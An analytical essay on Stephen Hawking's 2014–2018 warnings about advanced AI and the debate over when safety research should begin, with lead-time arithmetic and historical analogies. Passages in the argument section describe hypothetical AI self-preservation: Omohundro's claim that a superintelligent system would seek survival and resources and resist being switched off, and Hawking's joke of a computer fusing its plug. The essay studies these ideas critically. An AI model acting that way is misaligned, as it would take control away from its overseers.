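# Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI and the dispute over when research on them should begin

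## What did Hawking warn about, and what did he ask researchers to do?

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018), the British theoretical physicist known for his work on black holes, warned several times in his last four years that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end the human race. He also asked scientists to start researching prevention long before anyone could build such a system. Some AI researchers supported the request but saw no reason for alarm. Others called the work premature because they thought the danger was too distant, nobody could yet do the work well, or other work was more useful now.

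Several terms recur in the dispute. Human-level AI can do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as people. Hawking called it "full artificial intelligence" or "strong AI". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Long-term risk is the harm people expect from AI much more capable than the AI of their time, including loss of human control. Present harms, such as bias, surveillance and job loss, come from AI already in use. Safety research aims to keep AI systems under control and doing what people intend. Much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend.

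### The field in 2014

When Hawking took up the subject, AI systems did narrow jobs. The landmarks he could point to were self-driving cars, a computer that had won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the digital assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. Hawking, who had a motor neurone disease, depended on a modest form of AI himself. The Conversation reported in December 2014 that his new communication software modelled his past word choices to predict his next word, much as a phone keyboard does.

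Very few people studied long-term risk. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), two organisations did almost all the work in 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Together they spent $1.75 million. The Oxford institute worked mainly on broad strategy, while the Californian one did technical research with little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The estimate covers only groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It omits mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, some of which might have been relevant, because its relevance and budgets are hard to assess.

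The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave a similar warning and made a similar request in 1967, though Hawking's fame brought the message to a far larger public. Solomonoff wrote that very intelligent machines were not coming soon, but that the dangers were serious and the problems hard enough that many people should think about them in advance. He expected that people would go from having no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having a very intelligent machine in perhaps a month. A contributor to The Conversation recalled this passage in reply to Hawking and called Solomonoff prescient.

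### The statements, 2014 to 2018

Hawking set out the dangers of AI in order of how soon they might arrive in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article published by the Independent on 1 May 2014. He wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They feared that the Hollywood film *Transcendence* would tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. In the near term, they wrote, armies were considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring great wealth and great dislocation to the economy. Further ahead, they could imagine machines that outsmart financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons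 that people cannot understand. They wrote that the short-term effects would depend on who controls AI, and that "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

In the passage that people remember, Hawking and his co-authors compared AI to a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. Humanity would probably not just tell the aliens to call when they got here and promise to leave the lights on. The co-authors thought people were treating AI more or less that way, since little serious research went on outside a few non-profit institutes. They named the two above, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute.

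The comparison with aliens can show that a few decades' notice would be worth using, but not that AI was a few decades away, because the aliens announce when they will come and nobody had received such an announcement about AI. It also understates the case for research, since people can do nothing about the character of visiting aliens but a good deal about the design of machines they build themselves. The complaint about neglect came from people with a stake in the matter, as Moss (2014) noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre. The spending figures from AI Impacts nevertheless support the complaint, at least for research aimed explicitly at superintelligence. The Huffington Post ran the same article under a title that describes its purpose better, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, which is also the title of a short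 notice by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons.

Seven months later, on 2 December 2014, the BBC asked Hawking about the revamp of his communication technology. His answer included the sentence that made his warning famous: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," as quoted in Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking*. He said that the primitive forms of AI built so far had proved very useful, but that he feared the consequences of creating something that could match or surpass humans. He explained that such an AI would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, whose biological evolution is slow, could not compete and would be superseded.

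Hawking used "could" in the warning and "would" in the explanation, and he did not explain the difference. He also gave no probability or date. In the passages that the press repeated, he asked nothing of researchers, so anyone who knew only the interview missed the proposal he had made alongside his warning in May.

Hawking returned to the proposal in January 2015, when he signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. In October he answered questions from Reddit users. His answers, collected in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015), are the clearest statement of his position, partly because the questioners pushed back. One taught AI and told students that the media exaggerated the danger. Another had just graduated in the subject and thought that a machine able to threaten humanity was nowhere in sight. A biologist suspected Hawking of treating AI as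 a rival species. Hawking agreed with the teacher that the media often misrepresented the issue. Asked about unemployment, he said that the outcome would depend on how people shared the wealth that machines produce, and that he thought the trend so far was towards greater inequality.

The later speeches mostly repeat this material. On 19 October 2016 he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre, with a speech that the University of Cambridge printed in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He recalled that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014, and was glad "that someone was listening to me". In November 2017 he told the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, that effective AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation or the worst, and that "We just don't know." *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure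 Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill Us All* (Detrick, 2017) reports that only a week earlier he had told the magazine Wired that AI would eventually replace humans entirely. His confidence varied with the occasion, so no single quotation shows how likely he thought the worst outcome was.

*Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* is the AI chapter of Hawking's *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after his death. It reuses whole passages from the article, the Reddit answers and the speeches, so it does not independently confirm them. In one revision, Hawking repeated that little serious research had been done outside a few small institutes but added that this was changing.

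### The argument, step by step

Hawking never laid out his full argument in one place, but it can be pieced together. It starts from the claim that machines can in principle outthink people. In 2014 he and his co-authors wrote that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. In Cambridge in 2016 he said he believed there was "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. In the 2018 chapter he argued from biology that an earthworm's brain works much as a computer does and that evolution leads from earthworms to humans without any break in kind, so computers can emulate or exceed human intelligence. When a Reddit user asked whether a creature could ever surpass its creator, he replied that humans are smarter than their ape-like ancestors and that Einstein was smarter than his parents.

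This is the best supported part of the case, although it rests on the premise that thinking is a kind of computation, which some philosophers reject. It also supports the fewest conclusions, because an engineer cannot infer from the fact that something is physically possible how to build it or how long the work will take.

At Google's Zeitgeist conference in London in May 2015, Hawking said that computers would overtake humans "at some point within the next 100 years", according to Salon's *Stephen Hawking is still terrified of artificial intelligence* (2015). Tech Monitor has the softer "are likely to" and also reports his reasoning. He said computers had so far obeyed Moore's law, which he gave as a doubling of speed and memory every two years, while genetic engineering would raise human intelligence more slowly. Doubling every two years for a century multiplies computing power by 2^50,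 or about 10^15. In the 2018 chapter he gave the doubling time as eighteen months, which yields about 10^20, roughly a hundred thousand times more. His forecast was still a hundred years, so it evidently did not come from a calculation. It also assumes that the doubling continues and that intelligence grows with speed and memory, and Hawking argued for neither.

The next step in Hawking's argument is the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI design and each version speeds up the next. Hawking credited the idea to the mathematician Irving Good, who described it in 1965. He told Reddit users that once an AI becomes better than humans at designing AI, it can improve itself without human help. The result might be machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

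Whether the process explodes or peters out depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which Hawking did not discuss. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, ten redesigns take just under two years. If each later one instead takes twice as long, because the easy gains come first, ten take 1,023 years. Hawking asserted the first pattern in the BBC interview but elsewhere treated it as a possibility ("we may face"). The economist Robin Hanson uses the word "foom" for a stronger claim, a local intelligence explosion, in which one small team's AI quickly outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hawking did not say who would own the machine, and his published reasoning does not require foom, since many competing laboratories could also lose control of systems that redesign themselves.

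"The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," Hawking told the Reddit user who taught AI, disagreeing with how films portray the danger. He argued that a superintelligent system would be extremely good at reaching its goals, and that people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has no ill will toward ants but will flood an anthill if it lies where the reservoir is going. He said humanity should avoid putting itself in the ants' position.

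The example of the dam and the anthill shows that a powerful agent can do great harm through indifference alone, but not that an AI's designers would fail to give it acceptable goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, came closer to an argument for that. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he said that most of the final goals an artificial agent might have would lead to the destruction of humanity if the agent were capable enough to achieve them fully, although most of these goals are not evil in themselves. But designers do not choose goals at random, so a destructive goal is likely only if it is difficult to give an AI a good one. Hawking took that difficulty for granted. He also blurred his point about indifference in 2016, when he said that AI could develop "a will of its own" in conflict with ours, which suggests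 a rebellious robot more than an indifferent one. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quoted that phrase from Hawking's book.

The biologist on Reddit argued that living things compete for resources because natural selection favoured those that did, and asked why an AI, which has no such history, would take anything from anyone. Hawking agreed that an AI designed by people can in principle have any goals. But he replied with an argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an extremely intelligent AI will probably develop a drive to survive and acquire more resources, because both improve its chances of achieving whatever goal it has. For instance, a machine given the harmless task of proving theorems will prove more of them if nobody switches it off and if it has more computers.

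This argument meets the objection without appealing to evolution. However, it applies to systems that plan ahead in pursuit of a goal, and Hawking did not explain why future AI would be like that. On Reddit, he concluded only that such drives "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away". Predicting the end of the human race also requires the intelligence explosion, because otherwise people might notice the problem and correct it. The 2018 chapter closes with the question of whether humans could simply pull the plug, but Hawking answered with a joke in which people ask a computer whether there is a God, and the computer replies that there is now and fuses the plug.

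In nearly all the statements, Hawking also claimed that powerful AI must turn out to be either the greatest blessing in human history or the greatest disaster. He gave no reason to rule out a mixed result, and his own remarks on weapons and inequality describe one.

### What he asked for

Hawking and his co-authors said AI might end war, disease and poverty, and he did not ask anyone to stop developing it. In the 2018 chapter, the only thing he wanted halted was the arms race in autonomous weapons. The 2014 article asked everyone to consider what they could do now to improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks, but it contained no research programme. An earlier version, which Wei quoted that April in *We should take Skynet seriously*, specified "not only scientists, industrialists and generals".

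Hawking was more definite on Reddit. The recent graduate asked whether his warnings concerned current developments such as machine learning, or whether he meant people should prepare early for something in the distant future. "The latter," Hawking replied. He wanted researchers to change their goal from creating undirected intelligence to creating beneficial intelligence, and he gave two reasons for starting at once. AI researchers disagreed about how long human-level AI would take, so he said nobody should trust anyone who claimed to be sure it would or would not arrive within the questioner's lifetime. Working out how to make AI beneficial might also take decades, so research should start today rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

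Hawking accepted the graduate's contrast with current systems, but his first reason implies that the event the graduate called "distant" might not be distant. This is consistent with what he had said in May, because someone can think computers will probably overtake people within a century and still have no idea whether it will happen in a particular person's lifetime. His second reason concerns lead time, the years needed to find a solution and put it in place. If the lead time is thirty years, work that begins twenty years before human-level AI will finish ten years too late, and someone who does not know when human-level AI will arrive cannot tell whether it is already too late to start.

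The 2018 chapter gives a third reason. People misused fire repeatedly before they invented the fire extinguisher, but they may have only one chance with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, so they should plan ahead and get things right the first time. For AI, this argument again depends on an intelligence explosion. If systems improve slowly and fail in small ways first, people can learn from the failures, as they did with fire.

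None of the three reasons shows that research done decades in advance would be useful. Hawking said that solutions might take a long time to find, but he didn't explain what a researcher in 2015 should work on or how anyone would recognise progress on a machine that did not exist. Much of the later criticism was about this point.

### Murray Shanahan's reply

On the day of the BBC interview, several broadcasters asked Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, to assess what Hawking had said. Audioboom's *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014) introduces a programme on which he was asked how seriously to take Hawking. Imperial described him as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook.

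That description fits Shanahan's tone but leaves out how much he conceded. He told the BBC that there was no cause for panic, because he did not expect human-level AI within the next 10 to 20 years. He said that the AI community did not see the matter as a substantial worry, that the public was much more worried, and that the right position was probably somewhere in between. But he thought it was probably a good idea for AI researchers to start thinking about the issues that Hawking and others had raised. A version of this remark that circulates online adds "now" after "thinking" and "existential risk" before "issues", both in brackets, but neither addition is in the BBC's text. Without them, Shanahan still favours starting, but he is less specific about how urgent it is and which issues he means.

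Shanahan (2015) raised a concern close to Hawking's in *Minds Like Ours*, a talk given in Cambridge on 20 February 2015. He argued that an AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to control, especially if it could modify its own design. Shanahan added that there were other routes to human-level AI, and went on to consider a more human-like kind of mind.

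He was calm even though he thought human-level AI might be only decades away. In TechRadar's *AI will likely match human intelligence in the next 30 years*, he put the chance of it within 30 years at "better than fifty-fifty", while saying that researchers were still some way from understanding how to achieve general intelligence. By 2018 he was less willing to give a timescale. The Irish Times' *Machines won't be taking over yet, says leading robotics expert* reported that he told a Dublin audience that a number of conceptual breakthroughs would have to come first, that it was impossible to know when, and that those who worried about safety did not need to panic "just yet".

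Hawking and Shanahan, then, held similar views on what researchers should do. Shanahan saw no near-term danger and thought researchers should use the time this gave them to think. Louise Dennis, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, also saw no reason for much panic, since nobody was anywhere near the kind of AI Hawking was talking about, but this led her to a different priority. In *Hawking AI comments, no cause for panic*, she said that problems about ethics and autonomous systems were more pressing. Her university was then developing ways to prove that the intelligent components of a machine cannot do anything unexpected. AI Impacts left this kind of verification work out of its count of safety research.

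## Why prepare decades before the danger?

Hawking told Reddit users that research should start at once partly because it might take decades. The case for early research depends more on this reason than on anything he said about dates. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Once human-level AI exists, it could do very great harm unless people have already put in place a way to keep it under control.
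2. The lead time may be long, and nobody knows in advance how long.
3. Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, and it may arrive before the lead time is over.
4. Research that starts earlier finishes earlier.

It follows that researchers should start now if the work costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. Hawking did not defend the fourth premise or the condition about cost, so the argument is most open to dispute on those two points.

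Five years after his article with Hawking, Russell answered colleagues who thought superhuman AI was too far off to worry about. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he wrote that when to worry about a serious problem depends on how long a solution takes to prepare as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers in 2019 had found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he argued, nobody would have proposed waiting until 2068 to start work. He expected a worldwide emergency project instead, because people cannot say in advance how much time they will need.

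Russell's asteroid comparison shows that a danger's distance alone is no reason to delay work on it, but this doesn't mean work must begin today. Someone who was sure that deflecting the asteroid would take two years could accept Russell's principle and still wait until the 2060s to start.

### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a formula for a similar problem. Websites, banks and software companies rely on public-key cryptography, which lets computers agree on secret keys and check signatures without having shared a secret beforehand. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, a machine that calculates with quantum states, could break the methods in common use. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations need to replace these methods before anyone builds such a machine, and sooner still where information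 must stay confidential for a long time. Mosca's inequality expresses this as a rule. Organisations should act now if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years that data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change systems, and z is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the codes.

The rule includes x because an attacker can store encrypted messages today and read them later. Suppose an organisation's messages must stay secret for 10 years (x), it needs 15 years to switch to a new system (y), and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in 20 years (z). A message sent in year 12 must stay secret until year 22, but attackers can read it from year 20. Any message sent between year 10 and year 15 has the same weakness. To avoid it, the organisation would have had to start five years ago.

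For AI, z becomes the number of years until human-level AI arrives and y becomes the lead time. The secrecy term x has no clear counterpart, because a future AI cannot harm people of an earlier decade in the way a future quantum computer can expose letters they wrote. Setting x to zero reduces the rule to y > z, so for the same y and z, the case for acting now is weaker in AI than in cryptography. Estimates of y are also much less reliable in AI, because nobody has ever had to bring a human-level AI under control, while engineers have replaced cryptographic systems before and know roughly how long it took.

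If people knew exactly how many years the research will take (y) and how many years remain before the danger arrives (z), they would have little to argue about. If y is larger than z, work that starts today will finish too late, and if y is smaller, work can wait z − y years. The argument for starting now therefore depends on uncertainty about these numbers, and testing it requires probabilities.

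### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years and a 50% chance of arriving within 30. If the chance rises evenly within each period, it grows by one percentage point a year for the first 10 years and two points a year for the next 20.

If the solution takes 15 years and work starts now, it will be ready in year 15. The chance that AI has arrived by then is 20%, made up of 10% for the first ten years and 2% for each of the next five. If work starts in ten years, the solution will be ready in year 25, and the chance of being too late is 40%. If the solution takes only 2 years, the chance of being too late is 2% if work starts now and 14% if it starts in ten years.

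| Lead time | Chance of being too late if work starts now | Chance of being too late if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 14% |
| 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| 10 years | 10% | 30% |
| 15 years | 20% | 40% |

Every row uses the same forecast of when AI will arrive, so the difference between 2% and 20% comes entirely from the lead time. A year of delay has the same effect as a year of lead time because each makes the solution ready a year later. Researchers with a two-year problem could wait 13 years and run the same 20% risk as researchers who start on a fifteen-year problem today. Two people who agree about when AI will arrive can therefore disagree about whether to begin, because they expect the work to take different amounts of time.

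Waiting ten years adds 12 points to the risk even when the solution takes only two years, because AI may arrive during the wait. That figure assumes people wait the full ten years whatever happens. If they could rely on warning signs, they would start sooner and waiting would add less risk.

The comparison also assumes that a year of research now achieves as much as a year of research later. If researchers instead work at half speed for the first ten years because the systems they are studying do not exist yet, they will have done five years' worth of a fifteen-year task by year 10. They finish in year 20, and the chance of being too late is 30%. If the first ten years achieve nothing, the solution is ready in year 25 whether or not anyone started early, and the chance of being too late is 40%. The value of an early start therefore depends on the premise that Hawking left undefended.

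### Objections and replies

Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid, but nobody can calculate when human-level AI will arrive. This uncertainty about the date strengthens the case for starting early. If an asteroid were certain to arrive in fifty years and deflecting it took fifteen, people could safely wait thirty-five. In the invented example, waiting ten years doubles the risk.

In other respects, the case for starting early is weaker for AI than for an asteroid. The asteroid will certainly do harm if nobody deflects it, but AI may turn out to be easy to control. If the chance that AI would do great harm without a solution is one in ten, starting on the fifteen-year solution now instead of in ten years lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points, rather than the 20 it would be if harm were certain. Someone who fears human extinction may still think that reduction is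 worth a great deal of money.

Engineers also know what an asteroid is and why an early push works better than a late one. In a simple calculation that ignores the Sun's gravity, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second shifts its position by about 16,000 kilometres over fifty years, more than the width of the Earth, but by only about 300 kilometres over one year. No similar physical law makes early work on AI more effective, and researchers who wait will know more about the machine they have to control. Russell can reply that he used the asteroid only to show that a long-term risk can be a reason for immediate concern, and the comparison works for that purpose.

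Russell argued that not knowing how long a solution would take is a reason to start work on it. This is sound if an early start can help with the possible lead times. If the solution is equally likely to take two years or fifteen, the invented forecast gives an 11% chance of being too late if work starts now and 27% if it starts in ten years, so people should not plan as if they knew the problem was easy. But the solution might take a century or not exist, in which case research begun today would not produce it in time. The research could still be useful if it showed people that they needed another remedy, such as not building the machine.

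A critic can accept all this uncertainty and still argue that work done now will not shorten the lead time. Whether that is true depends on the kind of research, because some kinds need the finished system and others do not. The lead time also includes training researchers, persuading developers to use a solution and installing it, and some of this can begin before anyone knows exactly what the solution is. But if researchers who start early guess badly about what the machine will be like, they may work for years on a problem that never arises.

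The same reasoning also seems to require people to prepare for countless remote dangers, including a real visit from Hawking's aliens, since no one knows the date of or remedy for almost any imaginable disaster. Russell partly answered this objection in his reply to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell pointed out that people already devote huge scientific and technical resources to making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

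This is a good reason to put AI ahead of dangers that nobody is bringing about, but not ahead of engineered viruses or nuclear war, which people are also making possible. Ranking these dangers requires comparing how likely each is, how much harm it would do and how far a given sum of money would reduce it. The lead-time argument includes none of these figures, and it does not settle how much to spend. Russell imagined a worldwide emergency project for the asteroid, but a person could think the $1.75 million of 2014 far too little for AI and still see no need for a project on that scale.

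### Szilard and nuclear secrecy

History offers some evidence on whether early work shortens the lead time, although the few cases people cite are famous and may not be typical. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, dismissed hopes of getting power from transforming atoms as "the merest moonshine". The usual story is that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day, though historians disagree about the exact timing. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, and the reaction would grow until it released enormous energy.

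Szilard tried to control the danger of nuclear weapons years before anyone could build one. He patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning of bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. AI Impacts lists the patent among early efforts against future risks. In 1935 Szilard also proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that many people would think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

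Britain's leading physicists were unpersuaded. They regarded secrecy as alien to science and thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work. Weart notes that they were right about the mechanisms Szilard had in mind at the time. Szilard had described a chain reaction but had not found an element that could sustain one.

Chemists in Germany discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium atoms. Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the previous six years. Within about a week of the news of fission, three more physicists independently saw the possibility. One of them was Enrico Fermi in New York. When Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this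 meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking every precaution.

In the spring of 1939 Szilard and his friends persuaded laboratories in New York and Washington to hold back their results, and leading British physicists promised support. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. The team then published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, and Weart says this publication led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany.

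Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. By that summer a committee of American physicists was screening all papers on fission, without help from the government.

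It is hard to say how much difference this made. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises a case study by its researcher Katja Grace of what Szilard achieved. She concluded that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. His later efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, because that project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. The letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939 led to a government committee, which does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. MIRI acknowledged that nobody had independently checked these conclusions, though they are modest for an institute that was itself trying to reduce a risk far in advance. Ord adds that rival countries sometimes overlooked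 important results that physicists did publish, so the results kept secret might have gone unnoticed even if they had been published.

Less than twelve years passed between Rutherford's remark and the first atomic bomb, so an expert's confidence that something is impossible is a poor reason to delay preparing. But the case mostly supports waiting if the aim of early work is to shorten the lead time. Szilard's actions before the discovery of fission achieved little, and those that may have mattered came afterwards, when he knew which measurements were dangerous. Still, he could act within weeks of the discovery because he had been thinking about the problem for five years, and the plan he put to the French in 1939 resembled the one he had devised in 1935. He could not persuade other physicists in advance, and they changed their minds only after seeing fission and then war.

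### Asilomar

The technique that worried scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference already existed, although people often describe the conference as a case in which scientists foresaw a danger and prevented it. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but stopped after another scientist objected. In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific conference about methods that made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. Those present decided to write to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Their letter, reproduced by the American medical research agency NIH (2022), says that scientists "presently have the technical ability" to join DNA from different sources.

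In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary halt to some of these experiments, and every laboratory complied. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes the meeting that followed on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar in California. About 150 people attended, most of them American scientists, who were excited by the new research and terrified that they might create diseases by accident. They agreed to end the halt, recommended stricter safety measures for riskier experiments, and ruled out a few experiments altogether. The NIH made the resulting guidelines a condition of its funding.

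Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, asked how closely these events resembled preparation for AI, and found little evidence of any attempt to deal with risks at least fifteen years away. David Baltimore, an organiser, recalled that participants spent little time even on dangers five or more years ahead, because current experiments kept them busy. Grace concluded that the risks they addressed were "overwhelmingly immediate".

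The case therefore supports waiting. Scientists agreed on rules about twenty months after the first public alarm, close to the two-year lead time in the worked example. They could work quickly because they knew which experiments worried them, and because those who raised the alarm were leaders in the field who could stop the work while they thought. AI researchers who wait would need the same advantages. They would have to recognise the dangerous system before it did harm, and competing companies would have to agree to pause.

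Asilomar is also not evidence that rules made at short notice are good enough. According to Grace, the dangers turned out to be "close to non-existent", so events never tested the precautions. For example, the scientists had asked for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, but the strain that researchers developed was hardier than they believed. Grace also gave an example of how the value of precautions depends on the size of the danger. Suppose an organism escapes about once a month and safety measures halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organism causes a brief stomach ache, the measures halve the problem, but if it would destroy civilisation at once, they only delay that by about a month.

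The feared organisms never appeared. The precautions delayed some promising experiments, but they also improved safety in laboratories where many newcomers had no training in handling microbes. Early work on a remote danger is easier to justify when it is useful even if the danger turns out not to be real.

### Post-quantum cryptography

In December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to submit methods that would withstand attack by a quantum computer. The cryptographers spent nearly eight years proposing methods and trying to break them, and NIST published the first three standards in August 2024. But according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years to go from published standard to full use. Companies have to build the new methods into their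 products, and customers have to buy the products and fit them into existing systems.

On 27 October 2026, NIST published its final plan to replace encryption methods that quantum computers could break. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), organisations may use the old methods at their own risk after 2030, but NIST's standards will prohibit them after 2035. American federal agencies must change their most sensitive systems sooner, replacing how these systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign documents and software by the end of 2031.

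The plan acknowledges that these dates "leave little margin", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026). The article also cites an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and found that they had not prepared adequately. Some had not fully identified their vulnerable systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* reports that Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft plan to finish by 2029, but also quotes a consultant who thinks several large organisations are advertising their readiness more than they are changing their systems.

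By late October 2026, nobody had built a quantum computer able to break the codes, and forecasts differed widely. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives the mainstream range as 5 to 20 years. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* reports that Google and some others think such a machine could arrive as early as 2029, while many experts expect it in the 2030s. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre repeated its advice a day after an American advisory about a threat to some cryptographic systems now in use. The centre told organisations with valuable data or critical systems to complete their most important changes by 1 January 2031.

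Mosca's inequality shows why the agencies are short of time. Suppose an agency meets its deadline at the end of 2030 but sends a medical record using the old method shortly before then. If the record must stay secret for ten years, it needs protection until the end of 2040. An attacker who stores it will be able to read it before the ten years are up if a quantum computer arrives at any time in the 2030s, even though the agency met its deadline.

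Of the three cases, this one most strongly supports an early start. Cryptographers began without the dangerous machine and produced methods that people can use before it exists. If the switch to these methods finishes in 2035, the whole process will have taken about nineteen years. Finding and standardising the methods took less than eight of those years, so an estimate that counted only the research would have been too short by more than half.

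The comparison with AI is weaker for developing a solution than for installing one. Shor's work showed cryptographers what kind of attack to expect, so they could check a new code on paper for weaknesses a quantum computer might exploit. Safety researchers in 2015 had no such description of human-level AI. Even though cryptographers had one, NIST waited twenty-two years after Shor's result before it asked for new methods. Installing a solution could be quicker for AI if a few companies run the most capable systems on their own computers, because they would not have to replace equipment worldwide, though they would still have to agree to use the solution.

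## Which work is best done early, and which later?

Someone who wanted to reduce the risk from AI in 2014 could pay for a technical result, a student's training or an inquiry into which problems deserved attention. The value of each changes differently with time, but the worked example of lead times treated all early work alike. Two months after Hawking's article in the Independent, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described five effects that make the value of such work depend on when people do it, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

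### Five effects of timing

Nearsightedness is the difficulty of seeing what a distant problem will look like. Ord imagined someone who works for ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI was not the greatest danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Later tools may also make the work easier. For these reasons he thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

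He did not derive that figure, but simple arithmetic shows what assumptions it requires. Suppose early research has an even chance each of addressing the right risk, addressing the right part of it, and being work that nobody else would have done. If these chances are independent, its expected value falls to an eighth, and if later tools double the pace of research, it is worth a sixteenth as much as later work. If each chance is three in four, it is worth about a fifth as much, even with the doubled pace. A tenth is therefore a reasonable figure for someone very unsure what to work on, but too low for someone with good reason to think the problem is the right one.

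The other four effects favour an early start. One is course setting, which means checking whether people are working on the wrong things and redirecting them if they are. Ord's example was a movement that builds up specialists in one risk when it needs people with more general skills. Correcting this with thirty years left, rather than five, improves twenty-five more years of work.

Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a degree, better time management or political influence. A skill that makes a researcher 20% more productive is worth six extra years of work over the next thirty, but only one over the next five.

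Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might earn a few percent a year after inflation and so buy twice as much research in two or three decades. Ord expected more from movement building, which means persuading people to give time or money to the cause and to recruit others. He thought one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours later. At a steady growth rate of 15% a year, one hour would double in five years and take about 33 years to become a hundred. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse, and that growth levels off once the most easily interested people have joined.

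Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. If a solution needs five stages of research, each depending on the last and taking three years, it will take fifteen years even with unlimited staff. Serial depth therefore sets a minimum lead time, which makes it the effect that matters most to Hawking's argument, but it is also the one Ord was least certain of. He noted that examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. Some research probably needs more time. The post-quantum standards took nearly eight years, and cryptographers could not try to break a method until someone had proposed it.

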